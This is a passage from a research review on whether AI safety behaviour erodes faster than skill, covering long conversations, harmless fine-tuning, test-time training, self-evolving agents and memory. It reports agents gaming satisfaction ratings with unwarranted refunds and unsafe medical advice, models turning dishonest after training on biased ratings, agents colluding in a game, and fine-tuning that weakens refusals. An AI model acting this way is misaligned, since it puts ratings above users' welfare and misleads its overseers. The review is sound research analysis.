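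More recent work still finds the problem, though to varying degrees. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised code over eight turns as the user added requirements. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. On the medical questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for a patient's first question to 59.0 for later ones, although follow-up questions may be harder. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did worse when a task arrived in pieces, by amounts that varied widely with the model and the task. But conversation doesn't always cause such a loss, since at least one system in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that look up documents, kept nearly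 all its single-message performance.

### General unreliability or a widening gap

A fair comparison must measure skill and refusals in the same models at the same context lengths. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) come closest in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave four agents harmless and harmful tasks that required several tools, and inserted up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the task description.

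| Model | Success on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | fell from about 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell to zero | fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% (the paper gives both figures) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | fell by 10 percentage points | dipped slightly, then rose near the model's length limit |
| GPT-5 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | stayed very high |

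Only Grok's refusals clearly weakened, and by that point it could hardly complete any task, including the harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than its safety training caused the extra refusals. An agent may decline a task because it has lost track of it. Random text is a crude substitute for a real work session, and coherent text did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano, so these figures probably overstate the decline in ordinary use.

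Taken with the other experiments, this looks much more like a general loss of reliability than a decline specific to alignment. Skill fell in nearly every comparison, while refusals rose in some and fell in others. The exception is emotionally charged conversation, where both the simulations and OpenAI's experience indicate that safety weakens. We don't know whether skill weakens there too.

One result hints at an asymmetry between skills and values. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested how well models kept their positions on medical questions while a user repeatedly suggested wrong answers. Larger models were good at defending a correct answer but much worse at continuing to abstain (decline to choose any answer). In three models, the abstention rate fell by 29.5, 41.5 and 50 percentage points. Refusing a harmful request is also a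 form of restraint, so pressure might weaken refusals too while leaving the model's factual knowledge intact. But a model that refuses may know exactly why, whereas one that abstains is usually unsure. Researchers could test this by applying the same pressure to correct answers, abstentions and refusals in the same conversations.

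## Does training on harmless data cost safety more than skill?

A loss of safety from fine-tuning affects every later conversation, unlike drift within a single conversation. The deployer may not suspect the loss, because it can happen even when every training example is harmless.

Most later studies start from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B, on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. The collections were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain only text, and LLaVA-Instruct, which has questions about images. Each model went through its data once. Before and after training, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers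 that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

Harmful compliance rose in all five cases. Safeguards weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for most others. The models could still do ordinary tasks well, so they had not broken down generally. When the researchers mixed 250 examples of safe refusals into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmful compliance rate rose to 21.8% instead of 31.8%, but 1,000 examples worked no better. The view that adaptation has no direction of its own predicts that such examples would help, but by more than they did here.

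### Newer models and other languages

Both of those models are long out of date, and results on newer ones vary much more. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested six small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They wrote 1,000 everyday requests and answers with the help of another model, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them from English into eight other languages. They trained each copy of a model on one language, then gave it the same 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language.

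The study is best known for finding that Gemma 3 4B, after training on Portuguese, complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But its compliance with harmful requests in English barely changed after training on English, and generally fell after training on other languages. A company that tuned the model on Portuguese customer messages and tested it only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

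The smaller Gemma 3 1B did much worse. Its compliance with harmful English requests rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after English training and to 76.8% after Hindi training. Llama 3.2 3B also complied with harmful English requests more often, whichever of the nine languages it was trained on. Qwen3 0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2% to 36.5% after Hindi training, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged the model generally.

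Some of this variation is noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Harmful compliance rose substantially for both models on both datasets, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. One trained model refused a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

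Random variation of this size can't explain the 26-point rise that Qi and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, but it could explain many of the smaller differences between datasets or methods in studies that train each model only once. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, harmful compliance fell. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, so results from open models may not carry over to such services.

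### Why harmless data might weaken refusals

One explanation is that safety training is shallow. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(y₁ | request) × P(y₂ | request, y₁) × P(y₃ | request, y₁, y₂) × …

According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied Gemma and Llama 2 models, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with something like "I can't help with that", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. Training on harmless data mostly teaches the model to start answering straight away, which changes the tokens its refusals depend on. The paper proposes a form of fine-tuning that limits how much those first tokens can change.

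Safety training can affect more than the first few words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers at each position in the text. Training in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as the standard version, and the effect continued well beyond the opening. Training for other behaviors can also be shallow. A model that had learned to greet every customer by name should lose that habit just as easily, because the habit also depends on the first few words.

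*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a different explanation, which it calls elasticity. It treats training as a kind of data compression, since a model that predicts a text well could store it in fewer bits. Later training changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's compression of the safety data changes about 10,000 times as much as its compression of the pretraining data, and the model drifts back towards what it learned in pretraining.

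*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws two predictions from this theory. A pretrained model should resist safety training, and a more thoroughly aligned model should revert faster when something disturbs it, as a spring pulls harder the further it is stretched. The original experiments partly support the theory. Models unlearned alignment more easily than they had learned it, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. But the theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed that still needs testing.

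The multilingual results also fit poorly with elasticity. Hawkins and colleagues generally saw smaller changes in larger models, and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights complied with fewer harmful requests after harmless training. Elasticity, like shallowness, should affect anything a model learns late from a small dataset, so it gives no reason to expect safety to suffer more than a skill learned the same way.

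A third explanation is that some harmless examples change a model's weights in much the same way as harmful ones do. Fraser and colleagues cite He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to damage safety most. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, compared 100 Alpaca examples of this risky kind with 100 random ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of Llama 3.2 3B's answers rose from 1.11 to 3.70 after training on the risky examples and to 1.76 after training on the random ones.

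That comparison involved training all the model's weights. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the scores were only 1.18 and 1.31. Removing risky examples may not be enough to protect a model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that examples that conflict with safety can cause the damage on their own, but that it can also occur without them.

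Fraser and colleagues have better evidence that the content of the answers matters. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those answers. The model then complied with far fewer harmful requests than it did after training on the original answers. The questions and the training procedure were the same both times, so most of the damage must have come from something in the original answers that the model's own answers lacked, such as their content or format.

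### A fourth-power law for the loss

Springer and colleagues' main contribution is a mathematical account of how safety can fail even when training seems to leave it alone. Such failures are puzzling because safety appears to depend on a small part of a model. They cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed it. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it should almost always miss that part. If d of n possible directions matter for safety, only about d/n of the movement (measured by squared length) would fall in them. For 1,000 sensitive directions out of a billion, that is one millionth.

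Their answer is that training follows a curved path. Let θ be the model's weights and g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, so that training moves the weights in the direction −g. The Fisher information matrix F measures how much the model's answers to safety-related requests change when the weights move in each direction. For a small change Δθ,

safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Safety loss here means the average fall in the log-probability of the ideal answers. The theory has three conditions, in which P picks out the part of a movement that lies in the d most sensitive directions:

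1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of F, which give the sensitivity in each direction, then λ_d ≥ λ, while all those after λ_d add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: training starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so ‖P g‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the path then bends towards them, so ‖F^(1/2) P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ. The term ∇g g describes how the direction of training turns.

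It is like driving parallel to a cliff on a road that slowly curves towards the edge. The car's initial direction is safe, but the steering isn't. With a steady sideways acceleration, the distance moved towards the edge grows as t², where t is the training time. Safety loss grows as the square of that distance, which gives t⁴. In the early part of training,

safety loss ≥ c · λ γ² t⁴

for some constant c. If the loss follows this law exactly, doubling the training time multiplies it by 2⁴ = 16. A loss of 0.01 after 50 steps would become 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.81 after 150, so a developer who checked only at the start would see very little wrong.

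For plain gradient descent, t is roughly the learning rate (the size of each step) multiplied by the number of steps. Improvement on the new task is at first proportional to t, so halving t should halve the early gain in skill but cut the safety loss to a sixteenth. This is a good reason to keep t small.

The safety loss that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if all three conditions hold and the remaining error terms are small. One of those terms shrinks only as t³, so it could outweigh the t⁴ term very early in training. Springer and colleagues' main experiments confirmed the first condition and showed that the overlap between a weight change and the sensitive directions usually separated dangerous datasets from safe ones, though not with LoRA. The researchers did not test the t⁴ relationship itself, and measuring the third condition would take too much computing. Some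 of their results are also milder than the theory suggests. After LoRA training on maths problems or dialogue summaries, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10, practically unchanged from 1.11.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* describes the geometry differently. It finds that safety training makes a model less sensitive to changes in its weights, and that harmless fine-tuning then makes some later layers sensitive again. Both accounts could be right, since a model can be less sensitive overall and still have a few very sensitive directions. The fourth-power law also isn't specific to refusals, because Springer and colleagues' definition covers abilities such as medical accuracy too.

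### How much depends on the settings

Developers can avoid much of the damage through choices largely unrelated to the data. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on school maths problems and varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each user's message. They tested the model on new maths problems and 400 harmful requests.

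| Template | Maths problems solved | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chat format throughout | 20.3% to 33.4% | 2.8% to 11.0% |
| Alpaca's format, without chat markers, throughout | 9.1% to 34.0% | 16.3% to 57.5% |
| Chat format with a safety instruction throughout | 6.5% to 33.5% | 0% to 18.1% |
| Plain chat format in training, safety instruction added in use | 6.5% to 30.0% | 0% to 1.1% |

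In the first three rows, the model had almost the same maths skill after training, but its harmful compliance ranged from 11% to 57.5%. So how much skill a model gains doesn't determine how much safety it loses. In the last row, the model kept most of the maths gain and nearly all of its safety. Lyu and colleagues found that a model becomes much less safe on requests in the same format as its training data, but often stays safe when the format differs. Training with the safety instruction in place probably taught the model to answer everything even when the instruction was present, so the instruction lost its effect.

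The learning rate also makes a large difference. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally did more damage to safety. Hawkins and colleagues repeated some of their English training with a setting that weakened the changes. Gemma 3 1B's harmful compliance then rose from 30.2% to 44.1%, instead of to 65.5%, and Llama 3.2 1B's barely changed, going from 34.5% to 35.0%.

Gentler training need not cost much skill. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, taught Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools and compared two groups of settings. A lower learning rate with smaller batches (the number of examples per update) scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the sum

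U = Δ_L + Δ_R

where Δ_L is the gain on the new task and Δ_R is the change in the average score on earlier abilities, normally a loss. By this measure the gentler settings were better by 8.24 points, although a developer looking only at tool use would have chosen the others. Qi and colleagues had found smaller batches harmful, but at a high learning rate. At a low rate, they simply give the model more small steps in which to learn the task.

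The effect of longer training is less clear. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery. A late recovery can also be misleading, since Hawkins and colleagues found that harmful compliance often fell to zero after five passes, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. The fourth-power law covers only the start of training, so it doesn't predict these later changes.

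### Does safety go before other skills?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured skill and safety after the same training, as a test of the capability-alignment gap requires. They trained four models on four tasks with checkable answers, kept the version of each that did best on its task, and gave it 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, classified the answers. The table shows the share it classified as harmful.

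| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with written reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Accuracy on the trained task rose by 3 to 54 percentage points in all 16 cases. Harmful answers became more common in 11 cases and less common in five, but only four of the rises were larger than two points. The two largest rises are doubtful because, after training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

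Some of the skill gains are doubtful too. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B got 19% on the multiple-choice questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Part of its later improvement must have come from learning how to give its answer rather than from learning science.

Most often, the gap widened mainly because skill improved a lot while safety changed little. Qwen3 4B is an exception. After maths training, its wrong answers fell by about a third (from 42% to 27%) and its harmful answers fell by about two-thirds, so the gap narrowed when measured by failures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety sometimes recovers or improves. The results also depend on the test. After the same maths training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

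Safety still fares worse than the skill being trained, because the data improve that skill. It is fairer to compare safety with abilities that the data don't exercise, and in that comparison safety doesn't reliably decline first. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that training on code could cause severe losses in maths and other skills without affecting safety. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), which set out to reduce safety losses, Llama 3 8B also became worse at following instructions, especially after training on reasoning and medical tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points, and that scores on a hard test of instruction-following fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

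Larger models also lose some late-learned habits while keeping their knowledge. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material. They tracked many abilities and habits, including refusals of unsafe requests. Some of the clearest declines were in default behaviour and in robustness to changes such as a different language. After legal training, the largest model's scores for knowledge and instruction-following rose slightly, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

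Factual knowledge is a poor comparison for safety because it comes mostly from pretraining. Hawkins and colleagues used a short test of general knowledge as their main measure of capability, which weakens one of the main conclusions of their multilingual study, that safety and capability change independently. As harmful compliance rose, test scores tended to rise in Gemma 3 1B and fall in Llama 3.2 1B. These results still show that a developer can't use a knowledge test to check whether a model has stayed safe.

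*Retaining by Doing* (2025) is better designed for this question because it trains a model on one task and then tests it on the others, including two tests of safety. Joshi and colleagues revisited the study's worst case of forgetting, in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on general-knowledge questions. With gentler settings, the model learned the task at least as well, and its average score on earlier abilities hardly fell. But an average can hide a safety problem, since only two of the nine categories in their main set of earlier abilities are about safety. If one safety score fell by nine points and the other scores stayed the same, the average would fall by only one point.

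Even instruction-following is an imperfect comparison, because a model may have been trained on far more examples of it than of refusals. The imagined test with refusals and an unusual date format would avoid this problem, especially if a developer repeated it at several learning rates. The present results fit the idea that rough training damages whatever a model learned late and isn't currently being trained on, whether or not it concerns safety.

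## What do systems learn from their own outputs and results while in use?

The three views disagree most about systems that learn from their own work. These systems adapt using their answers, their past attempts and the ratings those received, often before anyone has looked at them. When a deployer fine-tunes a model, by contrast, somebody chooses the training examples.

### Why a few updates can raise skill

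In test-time training, the system often looks up examples similar to the question it has been asked, trains the model on them for a few steps, answers the question and then discards the changes to the model. This helps even when the examples come from the model's original training data.

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, attribute the gain from brief training to the model's limited capacity. A model handles far more concepts than it has separate internal features, so the concepts share features and interfere with one another. Its weights have to be a compromise between all the questions it might get. But any one question involves only a few concepts, and brief training can fit the weights to those while the model temporarily "forgets" the rest.

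In their simplified mathematical model, each answer depends on s concepts out of a total of d₁, and the network has only d₂ features. The squared errors are

one set of weights for every question: error = 1 − d₂/d₁

weights adjusted to each question: error ≤ constant × σ² · s · log(d₁/s) / k

where k is the number of similar examples and σ² is the noise in their labels. The first formula comes from a deliberately simple case in which always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875, which is hardly better. In the second formula, the total number of concepts matters only through a logarithm, so a model can be short of room overall and still do well on one question at a time. This assumes that the similar examples really do depend on the same few concepts.

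The gains in the image experiments were small and did not carry over to other images. Retraining a model's last layer for each test image raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4% on photographs and from 98.6% to 99.0% on handwritten digits. When ten of these adjusted models were each tested on the whole test set, average accuracy was 77.0% on photographs and only 36.4% on digits, so keeping the changes would have left the digit model misreading most digits. Language models also got better at predicting text, but larger models improved less.

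Hübotter and colleagues did not test safety. On their account, a model could forget its refusals while it works on a maths question, but they would return once the system discarded the updates. A system that keeps its updates lacks this protection. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that brief updates on the request itself weakened safety in several smaller models but barely did so in two larger ones.

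### Learning from a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning needs no similar examples and no correct answers. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and treats the most common one, ŷ, as correct.
3. Each attempt y earns a reward r(y), which is 1 if its answer matches ŷ and 0 if it doesn't.
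4. An update makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

The update moves the weights in the direction E[r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)], where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x.

The method works when a model's right answers agree and its wrong answers vary. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times and gets it right 26 times, while no wrong answer appears more than ten times. The vote picks the right answer, and training makes it more frequent. But if a common mistake produces the same wrong answer 30 times, the vote picks that answer and training reinforces it. The vote is a crude form of what Byrnes calls discernment, because it replaces an outside check with the model's own judgement.

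In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured skill and harmful compliance under this method. They trained five small chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on problems from an American school maths competition. In some runs they mixed in ordinary instructions or harmful requests. Each cell of the table gives maths accuracy, then harmful compliance on one test set, both in per cent.

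| Model | Before | Maths alone | With ordinary instructions | With harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 / 27 | 14.8 / 24 | 14.4 / 38 | 10.7 / 5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 / 22 | 37.7 / 21 | 33.7 / 25 | 35.0 / 10 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 / 9 | 10.8 / 7 | 6.2 / 22 | 6.1 / 2 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 / 5 | 31.5 / 4 | 16.9 / 20 | 18.1 / 1 |
| Llama 8B | 6.5 / 1 | 14.0 / 1 | 9.5 / 3 | 9.0 / 1 |

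Training on maths alone raised accuracy in every model but hardly affected harmful compliance, so the gap between skill and alignment usually widened because skill improved. Khattar and colleagues measured compliance on three test sets, and in 14 of the 15 comparisons it changed by six percentage points or less. The exception was Llama 3B, whose compliance on one set fell from 35% to 5%.

Adding 50 ordinary instructions to the maths problems raised harmful compliance in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them readier to follow any instruction. But the program took the last token of each attempt as its answer. That works for a maths problem, but agreement on an essay's last word is a poor sign of quality, so much of the reward may have been noise. Noise would also help explain the lost accuracy. Llama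 3B finished with fewer correct answers than it started with and about four times its original rate of harmful compliance.

Mixing in harmful requests mostly strengthened refusals. Across the five models and three sets of harmful requests, compliance fell in 13 cases, stayed level in one and rose in one. The rise was in Qwen 1.5B, which already complied with 82% of one set and ended at 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. However, Qwen 0.5B's compliance on the same set fell from 74% to zero, which contradicts that conclusion.

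Their explanation for why refusals gained more than compliance can also account for this. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 44 attempts comply with 44 different endings and 20 refuse with the same one, refusal wins the vote. A different way of extracting answers might have given quite different results.

Some of the apparent safety also came from models that had stopped working properly. Every run with harmful requests led to lower accuracy than runs on maths alone, and eight of the nine Llama runs ended below their starting accuracy. One Llama 1B model often replied that a question was a classic problem and the answer was 0. When the researchers rewarded Qwen 0.5B only if the winning answer was a number, both the extra refusals and the loss in maths disappeared. The rewards, rather than mere exposure to harmful requests, therefore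 seem to have caused both changes.

All five models are very small by current standards, and Llama 8B solved only 6.5% of the problems at the start. A stronger model would have more reliable votes in maths and firmer refusals, so these figures don't reliably predict how it would behave.

### Agents that train on tasks they set themselves

Code allows a better check than a vote, because a system can run a program and compare its output with the correct one. In a method called Absolute Zero, one model invents coding tasks, solves them and learns from whether a Python interpreter confirms its solutions. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of four models before and after this training.

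| Starting model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of requests for malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0% to 59.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8% to 57.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5% to 63.5% | 31.3% to 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5% to 60.8% | 32.5% to 5.0% |

Safety fell in every case, but these models weren't very safe to begin with. Two were base models without safety training, and the two coding models refused fewer than a third of requests for malicious code at the start. The results therefore don't show that self-training would weaken the safety training of a finished product.

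Two agents that began from more fully trained models are better evidence. AgentGen started from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B and trained on planning tasks in environments written by a language model. It also became less safe. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves, started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had preference training. The share of 140 risky tasks in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

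A more skilled agent will complete more unsafe tasks because it completes more tasks of every kind. But according to a judge model, SEAgent also attempted unsafe tasks more often than the original agent did in most categories. In one test, a user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the self-trained one edited the video.

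Shao and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero training on the two 7-billion-weight models, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Gradual losses are easy to miss, which *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates with a hypothetical loss of 1% per generation. After 50 generations, about 61% of the original safety would remain (0.99⁵⁰), yet a company that compared each version only with the one before might approve all 50. Real losses may level off.

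Choosing a system's design by its results can weaken safety without any training. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the arrangement of calls to Qwen2.5 72B that solved the most coding problems, leaving the model itself unchanged. The winning arrangement generated three answers and chose the best. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful compliance rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step sometimes chose a detailed harmful program over a harmless simulation of one.

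Another reason may be that a system looking for one good answer among several attempts will usually pass over a refusal if any attempt complies. If each of three attempts had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. This is close to the 5.6% the researchers observed, although attempts at the same request aren't really independent.

### Memories of successful work

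Shao and colleagues gave a memory to a coding agent whose weights were also fixed. The agent summarized its strategies for 50 real software problems in notes. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%.

The notes may not be the only cause, because the instructions changed too. Without the notes, the prompt only described the agent as a helpful coding assistant. With them, it also instructed the agent to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues did not test that instruction with an empty memory. The wording seems to matter a good deal, since refusals recovered to 66.9% and harmful compliance fell from 20.6% to 13.1% when they told the agent to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself.

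*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated household. Agents stored experiences from harmless tasks only, and the researchers measured harmful compliance every 20 steps. It rose sharply near the start and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined somewhat further in runs of more than 800 steps. By contrast, a change of subject could partly reverse the drift in long conversations.

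Agents can also learn from memory to seek good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In customer service, it also saw how often each type of action had succeeded, meaning it had earned a satisfaction score of at least 90. Agents often copied whatever had scored well. A service agent might offer a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one, and a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to stay calm and breathe deeply.

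Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved this way in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memory. The researchers had written the memories by hand to make a bad action look successful, so the rate doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. The fault also lay partly in the service prompt, which defined success as a high score, so the agents were doing much of what they had been instructed to do.

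To see whether the habit could form without handwritten memories, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5 72B. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The test was small, with ten questions every ten rounds, and the same model also played the customers. But the result suggests that a single rewarded mistake can change an agent's behaviour if its memory records the mistake as a success.

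### Differences between models and between raters

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of memory test on 11 newer models, again with 40 cases. The table shows the share of unsafe responses without and with the memory for four of the models.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 50% | 0% to 0% |
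| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% to 90% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% to 70% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 70% | 10% to 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |

The other seven models behaved much like Gemini and Grok. Averaged over the four fields, every model except Claude gave unsafe responses in 62.5% to 80% of cases when it had the memory. Most already did badly in sales without it, so the memory caused only part of the problem there. With about ten cases per field, differences of 10 or 20 points between models mean little, but the difference between Claude and the rest is too large to be chance.

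Claude's result shows that a misleading memory doesn't have to change an agent's conduct. The report doesn't establish what protected Claude, and the protection didn't extend to every kind of learning. In another test, agents wrote a software tool for one task and could then reuse it in a more sensitive one. Claude acted unsafely in 40% of the 25 cases and GPT-5.2 in 24%. Some failures of this kind are ordinary mistakes. One agent that Shao and colleagues studied built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients. An agent with good intentions could do the same if it knew too little about privacy.

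The best-controlled evidence about ratings comes from another experiment in the same report. Liu and colleagues had four open models talk to simulated users, some normal and some with biased preferences, and then trained the models on conversations the users had liked. Models trained on the biased users' favourites were consistently more dishonest than those trained on the normal users', meaning they more often contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. The training method was the same for both groups, so the ratings must have caused the difference.

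The researchers also compared training that imitated the selected conversations with a form of preference training, which can also learn from examples marked as bad. The biased ratings did somewhat less damage with preference training. Information about failures may therefore help, though the methods also differ in other ways.

### When easy successes teach the wrong method

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026), Han, Xiong and colleagues argue that experience can make an agent switch suddenly from the behaviour it learned in training to whatever its environment rewards. In their first experiment, the agent chose whether to solve a maths problem with Python, which deducted 0.7 units from its score, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one.

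On an easy problem that the agent can solve either way, reasoning earns 1.0 and Python earns 0.5. On a hard problem, Python is worth its extra cost of 0.5 if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/5.0, or ten percentage points. The best policy is therefore to use reasoning alone on easy problems and Python on hard ones where it helps by more than that.

The agents solved up to five easy problems, with a record of their rewards, and then faced a hard one. The researchers used 157 hard problems. Two of the models had extra training in using Python, one through preference training and the other through reinforcement learning.

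| Model | Python use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% to 47.1% | 32.5% to 25.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.2% to 24.8% | 54.8% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, preference training | 59.2% to 28.7% | 62.4% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 57.3% to 17.2% | 59.2% to 45.2% |

The first figure in each cell is the result with no easy problems, and the second is the result with five. Intended conduct and skill fell together, and the two specially trained models lost the most accuracy. In the model with reinforcement learning, Python use fell with each added easy problem, and the first caused the largest drop. This pattern looks more like ordinary learning than a tipping point.

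There are two reasons for caution. First, the starting condition had no history, so longer prompts might explain some of the decline. A comparison in which agents saw five hard problems first would have helped to rule this out. Second, a sample prompt in the paper lists a reward of only 1.2 units for a correct answer, even though it contains a hard problem. If the agents saw that figure, Python would have had to raise their chance of success by about 42 percentage points to be worth its cost, and avoiding it would often have been sensible.

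The second experiment put eight agents in a game where each could choose to "collude", and collusion succeeded if enough agents chose it. Success multiplied everyone's money by 1.2, while failure multiplied the colluders' money by 0.8 and left the others' unchanged. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B not to collude. When success needed four agents, the collusion rate was 76.8% for the original model, 57.1% after preference training and 35.7% after reinforcement learning.

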